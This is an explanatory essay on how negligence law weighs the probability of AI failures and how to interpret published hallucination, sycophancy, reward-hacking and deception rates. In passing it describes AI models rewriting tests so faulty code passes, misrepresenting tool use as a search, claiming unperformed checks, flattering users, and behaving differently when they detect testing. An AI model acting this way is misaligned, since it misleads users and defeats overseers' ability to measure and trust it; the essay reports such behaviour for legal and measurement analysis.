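# How Often AI Systems Fail, and How Negligence Law Weighs the Probability

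## What has to be shown about probability in a negligence claim

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that lets people recover compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. It covers car crashes and medical mistakes, and it covers AI systems without any new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. An AI developer that carelessly builds or releases a system may therefore be liable if the system injures someone or damages property.

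Whether conduct was careless depends a good deal on how likely it was to hurt someone. Courts have usually judged that likelihood by common sense. Measurements now exist for AI systems, but they vary widely. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared categories of failure and the most common was about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that US courts have only recently begun to hear the first large batch of tort suits about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He defends negligence as the main basis for such claims. Others prefer strict liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness, or the special rules for defective products. But Abungu points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that negligence claims will remain available even if courts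 come to treat AI systems as products.

### The elements, and where likelihood enters

A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the law compensates.

US courts divide causation in two, which is why Abungu counts five elements. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Proximate causation, or scope of liability, means that the harm is close enough to the danger that made the conduct careless. US courts consider likelihood as part of foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person would have anticipated, when they assess duty, breach and proximate causation.

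The role of foreseeability is most disputed in the duty element. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railroad guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, would have recognised a duty to everyone and considered foreseeability under proximate cause. The great majority of states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but Arizona and Wisconsin do not, according to Abungu, who relies on a survey of state case law by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi.

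The disagreement matters in practice because judges decide duty and juries usually decide breach. In a state that treats foreseeability as part of duty, a developer with a very low failure rate can ask the judge to end the case before a jury weighs the evidence. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, opposes this use of foreseeability. According to *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009), the Restatement's drafters reasoned that the degree of foreseeability belongs to breach, and that a judge who rules on it as a question of duty takes over the jury's work. The Restatement is not a statute, so courts can reject it.

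To decide breach, the jury considers how likely injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example of Cardi's in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The relevant likelihood is that of the whole range, regardless of which accident followed.

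The scope-of-liability rule in Section 29 of the Restatement then limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the standard illustration, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent because the child might fire it, so under this rule the father is not liable for the bruised foot. Zipursky observes that a dropped gun is still perfectly foreseeable, so the Restatement's test and a plain foreseeability test can give different answers. By the same logic, a plaintiff who calls a chatbot unsafe because it invents medical facts cannot rely on the rate of invented facts if the injury came from the chatbot's praise for a reckless plan. The plaintiff would need a separate argument about the risk of such praise and evidence of how often it occurs.

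Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the danger in general terms and defendants to stress the particular chain of events. The level of detail affects the probability, because "the assistant gives someone harmful advice" is bound to be more probable than any one chain of events that leads to it.

The standard of proof in a civil case normally requires the plaintiff to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true. The injury itself need not have been more likely than not when the defendant acted. For example, a plaintiff can prove conclusively that a defendant ran a one-in-a-thousand risk.

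### The Hand formula and the Restatement factors

The best-known statement of how likelihood bears on breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced it, and sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the man who looked after the barge, had left the previous afternoon. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

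Hand reviewed a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He concluded that the owner's duty depends on three variables, which he put into algebra. A defendant is negligent in omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

Hand gave no figures, but he said the probability varies with place and time, rising when a storm threatens or in a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly moving barges. He also did not treat the burden as only a matter of money, since a bargee who lives aboard must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held only that, with barges coming and going all day in wartime, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

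Section 3 of the Restatement contains much the same idea in words. A person is negligent if they do not use reasonable care under all the circumstances. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an open casebook, reproduces the three "primary factors" for deciding whether care was reasonable: the "foreseeable likelihood" that the conduct will cause harm, the "foreseeable severity" of that harm, and the burden of precautions that would remove or reduce the risk. The word "primary" leaves room for other considerations, and the section does not require a jury to multiply likelihood by severity. A provision of California's Civil Code is vaguer still, making people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" without mentioning probability.

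The word "foreseeable" affects what counts as P. Zipursky, commenting on the 2005 draft of the section, explains that negligence law considers the probability as a reasonable person would have seen it beforehand, not as it appears in hindsight. A failure rate that researchers publish a year after an accident is therefore not automatically the P of the formula, though it may be good evidence of what the developer could have found. According to the draft's comments, reasonable care also sometimes includes taking steps to learn how probable an injury is. A developer that never measured its system's failures therefore cannot count on ignorance to excuse it.

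### Four failure modes

Published rates concern defined kinds of failure, and four kinds account for much of the evidence.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, someone asks a chatbot when the local pharmacy closes, and it gives a precise time that has no basis. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a user proposes to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant.

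Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success, such as a test or a grader, without doing the intended task. For example, a coding assistant asked to fix a bug might rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes. Deceptive behaviour is output or action that misrepresents what the model did, knows or intends, as judged by a stated grading rule. An assistant might report checking a website it never opened. The definition includes a grading rule because nobody can look up a model's intentions, so studies count the outputs that fit the rule.

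The categories overlap. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The company classes this as reward hacking, but the false presentation would fit many definitions of deception. Two studies can therefore classify the same conduct differently, so a lawyer needs to read their grading rules before comparing their headline rates.

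### Tests that provoke failures, and rates in use

An incidence rate is the share of answers, conversations or other stated units in which a defined failure occurs. Most published rates come from elicited tests, which use prompts or scenarios written or selected to bring out the failure. A deployment rate is the incidence rate measured on real use of a released system.

The difference is like that between a crash test and road accident statistics. A crash test shows what happens to a car in a collision, but not how often drivers collide. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives three reasons why ordinary safety tests reveal little about how often a model fails in use. The tests may cover too few of the ways people use the model. Their prompts are a deliberately skewed selection of possible inputs.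 And models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

A high score on an elicited test is still useful to a plaintiff. It shows that the failure is possible and under what conditions, and a developer that ran the test will find it hard to deny that it knew this. Elicited tests are also better for measuring very rare and very serious failures. OpenAI says that its method of estimating deployment rates cannot be expected to measure behaviour in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. But an elicited test does not supply the P of the Hand formula without further work.

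### Whether a failure occurs, and how often

Arguments about AI harm often confuse how well established it is that a failure occurs with how often it occurs. A plaintiff cites many papers documenting a failure, as if the number of papers showed that it was common. A defendant cites a very low rate, as if that made the failure speculative.

Calculator hacking shows that a developer, even with access to its own traffic, can be sure that a failure exists and still be badly wrong about its frequency. OpenAI has named the behaviour, described it and built a grader to detect it, so there is no serious doubt that it occurs. Williams and colleagues found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies that they sampled from real use of GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800. Their forecast, fixed before they looked at those measurements, was 1.7 per 100,000, too low by a factor of 21.

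A high failure rate can also rest on poor evidence. A test may produce a rate of 60%, for example, with a grader that often mislabels good answers.

An older example is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), in which an insulation worker sued manufacturers that had never warned him about asbestos dust. Doctors had accepted by the mid-1930s that the dust caused asbestosis, a lung disease, but it was much less clear how often insulation workers contracted it. A 1945 survey of shipyard workers found only three cases and concluded that the work was relatively safe. The count was low largely because 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to show. Some thirty years passed before anyone had a good estimate of its frequency. A 1965 study of 1,522 union members found signs of the disease in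 almost half.

In a negligence claim, evidence that a failure occurs bears mainly on foreseeability and on what the defendant knew, while evidence of how often it occurs bears on how much care the defendant had to take.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

FindLaw's dictionary defines actual knowledge as "direct and clear awareness" of a fact. The law treats a defendant as having constructive knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have known it. An internal report of a failure is evidence that a developer had actual knowledge. Published research can establish constructive knowledge even if nobody at the company read it.

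The standard for manufacturers is demanding. In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, who must keep up with scientific discoveries and test the product. The jury had found for the worker under strict liability, but the court said the foreseeability requirement in failure-to-warn cases is the same as in negligence. However, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another strict-liability case about asbestos warnings, the California Supreme Court allowed manufacturers to defend themselves with evidence that the science of the time could not have revealed the risk.

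Under these rules, a developer that investigates its system creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them. A duty to test only partly counters that incentive, because a plaintiff must first discover that the testing was inadequate.

### The order of work

Anyone arguing from probability must first decide what counts as a failure and over which uses to count it. Without those decisions, they cannot interpret the published rates for hallucination, sycophancy, reward hacking and deceptive behaviour, or adjust them for the prompt, model and task in the case. If the developer made the disputed decision before releasing the system, the deployment rate has to be an estimate. Most failures injure nobody, so the next step is to convert the failure rate into a chance of injury. The remaining questions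 are legal: whether the law treats so small a risk as foreseeable, how the risk compares with the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it, and what a developer must do about a failure that is rare but well documented.

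## Choosing what to count and over what

The denominator of an incidence rate is the number of units checked for failures. Whoever publishes a rate has decided what counts as a failure, what to divide by, which uses to sample, and who or what does the grading. Each decision can change the rate greatly even when the model stays the same.

### The event

Most factual tests would count the chatbot's wrong closing time for the pharmacy as a hallucination simply because the time is wrong. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic uses a narrower category, "fabricated facts", which covers a reply only if the model presents something as true although its own written reasoning indicates that it is not. Williams and colleagues found 322 such replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, or about 0.3%. That figure is not the rate at which ChatGPT gets facts wrong, because it excludes wrong replies where the reasoning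 shows no doubt.

The same study has separate categories for concealing uncertainty and for lying about the results of tools. Each category has its own grading prompt, so one reply can fall into several, and adding the rates together may count that reply more than once.

The safest way to define the event is to start from the injury. A customer sent to a closed pharmacy loses the same amount whether or not the model was uncertain, so the relevant event is a wrong answer. If the complaint is that the developer released a product that knowingly misleads people, fabricated facts are more relevant.

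### The denominator

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that journalists often quote for hallucination. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. On its results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company defines the rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

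GPT-5.5 shows how much this matters. At its highest reasoning setting it answered 57% of the questions correctly, according to an earlier results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A blog post that repeats the company's figures, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), puts its hallucination rate at 86%. Someone who reads only the second number may think that the model is wrong six times out of seven. In fact the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that it did not get right:

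0.86 × 0.43 = 0.37

About 37% of all GPT-5.5's answers were wrong. This is consistent with its overall benchmark score of 20, which is the percentage of correct answers (57) minus the percentage of incorrect ones (37).

Professional writers also get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those figures can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46% that were not correct, so about 40% of all answers were wrong.

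The same calculation works for newer models. The results page gives Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the current version, 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so its wrong answers cannot exceed 4% of the total, whatever its accuracy. The figures for the two preceding Claude models come from a September article by Artificial Analysis (2026).

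| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | v1 | 54% | 88% | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | v1.1 | – | 4% | at most 4% |

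The hallucination rate rose by nine percentage points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but the share of all answers that were wrong rose by less than two. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions and got more of them right. A plaintiff would cite the rise in the hallucination rate, while a defendant would cite the smaller rise in the share of wrong answers.

The share of all answers that are wrong is closer to P in the Hand formula, because it is the chance that someone who asks such a question gets a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is better evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, which matters if the plaintiff argues that the developer should have trained it to abstain. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

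OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses "hallucination" for a different fraction, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini hallucinated on 75% of questions by that measure and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, although their accuracy was almost equal at 24% and 22%. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Under Artificial Analysis' definition, their hallucination rates would be about 99% and 33%.

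The error rate also depends on whether claims or replies are counted. In a chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the individual claims made by the model o3 were incorrect, but 22.0% of its replies contained at least one major incorrect claim. A long reply can contain many claims, any of which may be wrong. The ratio between the two rates varies by model, and for gpt-5-thinking they were nearly the same, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of replies. The rate per reply is the relevant one for someone who relied on a whole reply.

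### The population and the system

Even the right fraction describes only the kinds of use that were sampled. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith, introduced the benchmark, in which models answer from memory, without search tools or supporting documents. An AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

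According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company updated the test by removing questions that models had come to answer too easily, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones, leaving 3,000. This makes the test better at separating strong models but less like everyday use. Most models score lower on the new version even though they haven't become worse, and the company warns against comparing scores across the two versions. So 12% is the rate at which Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to hard questions from memory. The risk is different for a person who asks a chatbot with web search an easy question.

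A table may list results from more than one model under a single name. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a fallback that sends messages flagged for safety to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback was used in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's main set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Anthropic put the figure for ordinary sessions at under 5%. A lawyer needs to ask about the fallback if the client used the model without it, or to find out which model gave the harmful answer.

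Published figures for Fable 5 vary even on the first version of the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave a hallucination rate of 55% when the model launched in June, the blog post gave 48% later that month, and the company's September article gave 63.6%. The figures may come from different settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, but it is unclear whether that affected the September figure. A quoted rate therefore needs a date and a setting as well as the model's name.

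### How OpenAI measured ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's 2026 study provides the most detailed public example of a deployment rate. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the periods when four successive models were in use, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, between 12 and 26 March, and about 200,000 came from each of the three earlier models.

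The researchers first removed identifying information. They wrote a grading prompt for each of 20 kinds of failure and finalized it before measuring. GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, applied the prompts and labelled only the last reply in each conversation. For kinds of failure such as fabricated facts, the grader could also read the model's reasoning, which outsiders normally cannot see. The rate is the number of flagged replies divided by the number graded, expressed per 100,000 replies.

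The sample leaves out a good deal of OpenAI's business:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations;
- the API, through which other companies build the models into their own products;
- Codex, the company's coding agent;
- Temporary Chats, and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models;
- conversations with file attachments, and those of OpenAI's own employees.

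The main study also covers only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. Its rates do not cover a hospital that uses the model through the API, a law firm on an Enterprise plan, a tenant who uploads a lease and asks what it means, or people who choose a Temporary Chat, perhaps because the subject is sensitive. The rate for these groups could be higher or lower. A defendant who cites the ChatGPT rate in a case about an uploaded document should have to explain why it applies.

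The rate also depends on when it was measured. For the earlier models, the researchers found that the rate of a typical failure often varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives the model, during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

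Williams and colleagues report what their graders flagged, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. The observed rate combines real failures that the grader caught with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

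Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this correction for medical screening tests, under the name of the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The effect can be drastic when failures are rare. Suppose that 35 replies in 100,000 are real failures, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It catches about 31 of the 35 failures but also wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,965 replies. The observed rate is therefore about 131 per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Putting the observed rate into the formula gives the true rate of about 35 per 100,000.

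The same grader would slightly understate a common failure. If 37% of replies were really wrong, it would flag about 33%, because there would be many more failures to miss and fewer good replies to flag by mistake. A specificity of 99.9% is therefore reassuring for a benchmark that measures common failures, but almost useless for measuring a rate of a few per 100,000.

If the observed failure rate is low, the grader's specificity must be high. The observed rate of calculator hacking, the false searches described earlier, was 35.2 per 100,000. False alarms cannot exceed the total number of flags, so the grader must have correctly passed at least 99.96% of acceptable replies. The true rate could still differ substantially from the observed one. If half the flags were false and the grader missed nothing, the true rate would be about 18 per 100,000. If every flag was right but the grader caught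 only half the failures, it would be about 70.

An audit can narrow the range. The rate implies about 250 flagged replies for GPT-5.4, few enough for people to read them all and work out what share are real failures. The true rate is then the observed rate multiplied by that share and divided by the sensitivity. Finding what the grader missed is much harder. In the example above, it misses 3.5 failures per 100,000 replies, so a reviewer would need to read about 29,000 unflagged replies to expect to find one. Researchers can instead test the grader on known failures, but those may be easier to spot than the ones it misses in real use.

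Graders also differ in what they have to judge. On AA-Omniscience, the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each answer with a reference answer. OpenAI's grader has no answer key, so it has to interpret the conversation and the model's reasoning. It also comes from the same family as the models it grades and may overlook the same errors they do. Artificial Analysis uses panels of judges from three companies on another of its benchmarks to reduce this kind of bias.

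### Confidence intervals

A sample gives only an estimate of the rate, even if the grader is perfect. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of units in the sample. If researchers drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For calculator hacking, with p at 35.2 per 100,000 and n at about 700,000, the interval runs from roughly 31 to 40 per 100,000. The error bars in the study's charts of these rates show one standard error, so they are only about half as long as a 95% interval.

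This formula works badly when there are few failures. With three failures in 100 answers, it gives a range from slightly below zero to 6.3%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 1.0% to 8.5%. An expert who offers a rate based on a few failures should use the Wilson interval or something similar.

The choice of denominator also affects precision. Fable 5.2 answered 12% of 3,000 questions incorrectly, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Its hallucination rate is calculated only from the roughly 630 questions it did not answer correctly, so the margin is about four points. As models improve, this rate will be based on fewer questions.

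Both formulas assume that the units are independent, as coin tosses are, but replies to the same user are not. Someone who asks ChatGPT to add up expenses every evening may trigger calculator hacking repeatedly, while someone who uses it for poetry never will. Ten failures from one user are therefore weaker evidence of the general rate than ten failures from ten users. Grading only one reply per conversation helps, but the same person may have many conversations in the sample.

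Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per user and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same user. Suppose the 700,000 replies came from 100,000 people, seven each, with a correlation of 0.1. The variance would be 1.6 times as large, and the interval for calculator hacking would widen to about 30 to 41. A stronger correlation or a few very heavy users would widen it further. A developer can avoid these assumptions by resampling whole users from its own logs, but this requires user identifiers, which outsiders may not have.

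A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for a biased grader or for people the sample left out, and with 700,000 replies those are probably the larger problems.

### Questions to put to a quoted rate

- What exactly counted as a failure, and could that failure have caused this injury?
- What is the denominator: all questions, only those not answered correctly, claims, replies, conversations or users?
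- Where did the sample come from, and does it include people who used the system as the injured person did?
- Did anyone choose the prompts because they were difficult or had caused failures before?
- Which model, settings, tools and fallback produced the answers, and on what dates?
- Who or what graded them, what could the grader see, and how often does it err in each direction?
- How many failures lie behind the percentage, and does the interval allow for repeated use by the same people?
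- Does the number match the original source? Williams and colleagues at first registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, and later corrected this transcription error to 267.7.

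## Hallucination rates in tests and in use

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report issued with the model in August 2025, gives two very different error rates for gpt-5-thinking. The model gave wrong answers to 40% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, but OpenAI found a major factual error in only 4.8% of its replies to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. A plaintiff would quote the first figure and a defendant the second, though both may be accurate, since they measure different things.

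### Answering from memory

For that report, OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web access, so the models had to answer from memory. Much of a model's error rate on such a test depends on how often it guesses instead of abstaining. o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, because the second model abstained on about half of them. Its accuracy was only two percentage points lower than o4-mini's. Both models are now old, but the comparison still shows how much abstaining affects error rates.

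OpenAI blames hallucinations partly on how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. A model that names a random date when asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Some errors also originate in training on large amounts of text, because birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. OpenAI nevertheless says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A plaintiff could cite this as the developer's own statement that a precaution exists, although a chatbot that declined half of all questions would be much less useful.

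SimpleQA also contains errors, and a mistake in its answer key can make a correct answer look like a hallucination. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, found incorrect labels, redundant questions and an uneven mix of topics in the test, and built a cleaner set of 1,000 prompts called SimpleQA Verified.

On the cleaner test, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 28% may include questions the model declined to answer as well as hallucinations, because abstaining also lowers accuracy.

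*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports wrong answers and abstentions separately for a multilingual test. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and answered "Unsure" on 55.2%, which leaves about a third correct. Its failure rate was about two-thirds if abstentions count as failures, or about one in eight if failure means misleading the user.

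Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower. Fable 5.1 changed in much the same way on AA-Omniscience. A newer model can therefore give its users more wrong answers even when it also gives more correct ones, and a plaintiff who received a wrong answer could ask why the developer let abstention fall.

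### Replies to ordinary ChatGPT prompts

For its 2025 check, OpenAI gave models with web access prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, also with web access, looked for major and minor factual errors in the replies. The results are much closer to ordinary use than SimpleQA's, but they are not quite deployment rates, because OpenAI does not say that users received these replies.

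| Model | Wrong on SimpleQA, no web access | Replies with a major error, browsing enabled | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.8% | 8.3 |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 11.6% | 4.1 |
| o3 | 46% | 22.0% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 20.6% | 2.5 |

The last column shows that no fixed factor converts the test rate into the rate on ordinary prompts. On SimpleQA, o3 did only slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking, but its replies to ordinary prompts contained major errors more than four times as often. An expert who applied one model's conversion factor to the other would be wrong by a factor of four.

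Browsing explains part of the gap. In a set of factuality tests reported by The Decoder, GPT-5 scored 77.7% when it could search and 55.8% when it relied on memory. The search and memory tests measure different skills, so search may not account for the whole difference. ChatGPT browses by default, but OpenAI says many API requests do not use browsing tools. If a pharmacy builds its own chatbot through the API without a search tool, the closed-book rate may be a better guide to its errors than the ChatGPT rate.

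Tests with short questions also miss some differences between models that appear in long answers. OpenAI tested the models on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not it could browse, although the two models had performed almost equally on SimpleQA.

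The 4.8% is also low because it counts only major errors. On average, gpt-5-thinking's replies contained 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of all its claims had a major or minor error. If OpenAI pooled the claims from all the replies, that makes about 0.34 wrong claims per reply:

7.2 / 0.955 × 0.045 ≈ 0.34

The share of replies with any error must therefore be between 4.8% and about 34%, and it would reach 34% only if no reply contained more than one error. The grader decides which errors are major without knowing what the user will do with the answer. A pharmacy's closing time, if wrong, might look minor in a long reply about a neighbourhood, but it would be major for a user who needs a prescription that evening.

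### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI had people independently check claims that the grader had extracted from the replies. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. When the company examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people missed.

The 75% agreement is some reassurance, but it is hard to interpret when errors are uncommon. If 4.5% of claims are wrong, a useless grader that passed every claim would agree with a perfect checker 95.5% of the time. OpenAI does not explain in the card how it chose the claims for this comparison, and a sample with many doubtful claims would produce less agreement than a random one. An opposing expert should ask for the disagreements in each direction to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

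A later check gave different results for what appears to be the same model. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports major errors in 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, up from 4.8% in the first check, but puts the share of incorrect claims at about 1.1%, down from 4.5%. A change in the prompts, the grader or the version of the model could explain these differences. Comparisons between system cards are therefore risky. Within the later check, GPT-5.1 Thinking had major errors in 8.8% of responses and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 5.8%.

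### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

OpenAI's 2026 study of ChatGPT traffic reported much lower rates. Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies (about one in 310) and concealed uncertainty in 247 (about one in 405). The 0.32% rate for fabricated facts is about a fifteenth of the 4.8% from 2025, which might suggest that ChatGPT had become fifteen times as reliable.

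A model's error rate in a test can be very different from its rate in use. OpenAI measured both for GPT-5.2. The model made a major error in 5.8% of responses in the factuality check, more than 20 times the rate of fabricated facts in its traffic, which was about 0.27%. The rate of fabricated facts also rose by about a fifth from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

Most of the difference probably comes from the 2026 study's definition of fabricated facts, which excludes errors where the model's reasoning shows no doubt. If a model confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the error should count in the factuality check but not as a fabricated fact in the 2026 study.

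The studies also used different grading methods and samples. The 2025 grader compared claims with information on the web, while the 2026 grader looked for a conflict between the reply and the model's reasoning. The newer study covered replies that users actually received, but it left out some users, including those who uploaded files.

Concealed uncertainty means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. Such a reply may still be correct. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit. The model's reasoning includes the fact that the answer depends on the state, but its reply is simply "no," which happens to be correct where the tenant lives. The 247 per 100,000 is therefore not a count of wrong answers.

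One reply can fall into both categories, so between 322 and 569 replies per 100,000 have at least one of these failures. A defendant who offered even the upper figure, about 0.6%, as the chance of receiving a wrong answer would probably understate that chance by a wide margin.

The measured rate of fabricated facts may also be unreliable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on seeing the model's intent in its reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly. If so, the measured rate could fall while users received just as many false statements.

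The other problem could make the rate too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal information may cause false positives for fabricated facts. The card does not explain how. One possibility is that the software replaced a name in the reply but left a different one in the reasoning, in which case the grader might find a contradiction that was not in the original conversation. The GPT-5.4 study also used conversations with personal information removed, so its rate may also be too high.

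### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a different kind of test, run on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The card's section on hallucinations gives no closed-book score and no rate for ordinary use.

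The card warns that the error rates in this test should be much higher than those in ordinary use, so a plaintiff can't use them as the probability that a typical user receives a false answer. The sample may also omit the errors most likely to injure people, because users can flag only the errors they notice, and someone who notices a wrong dose is unlikely to take it.

The selection may also exaggerate a new model's improvement. If OpenAI chose conversations because an older model had failed in them, a new model with the same overall error rate but different weaknesses would probably do better than the older one on that set. A separate random sample of conversations would show whether the improvement was general.

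Even on flagged conversations, the size of an improvement depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per reply. The 3% figure is the relevant one for a user who relies on the whole answer, and it is a slight improvement.

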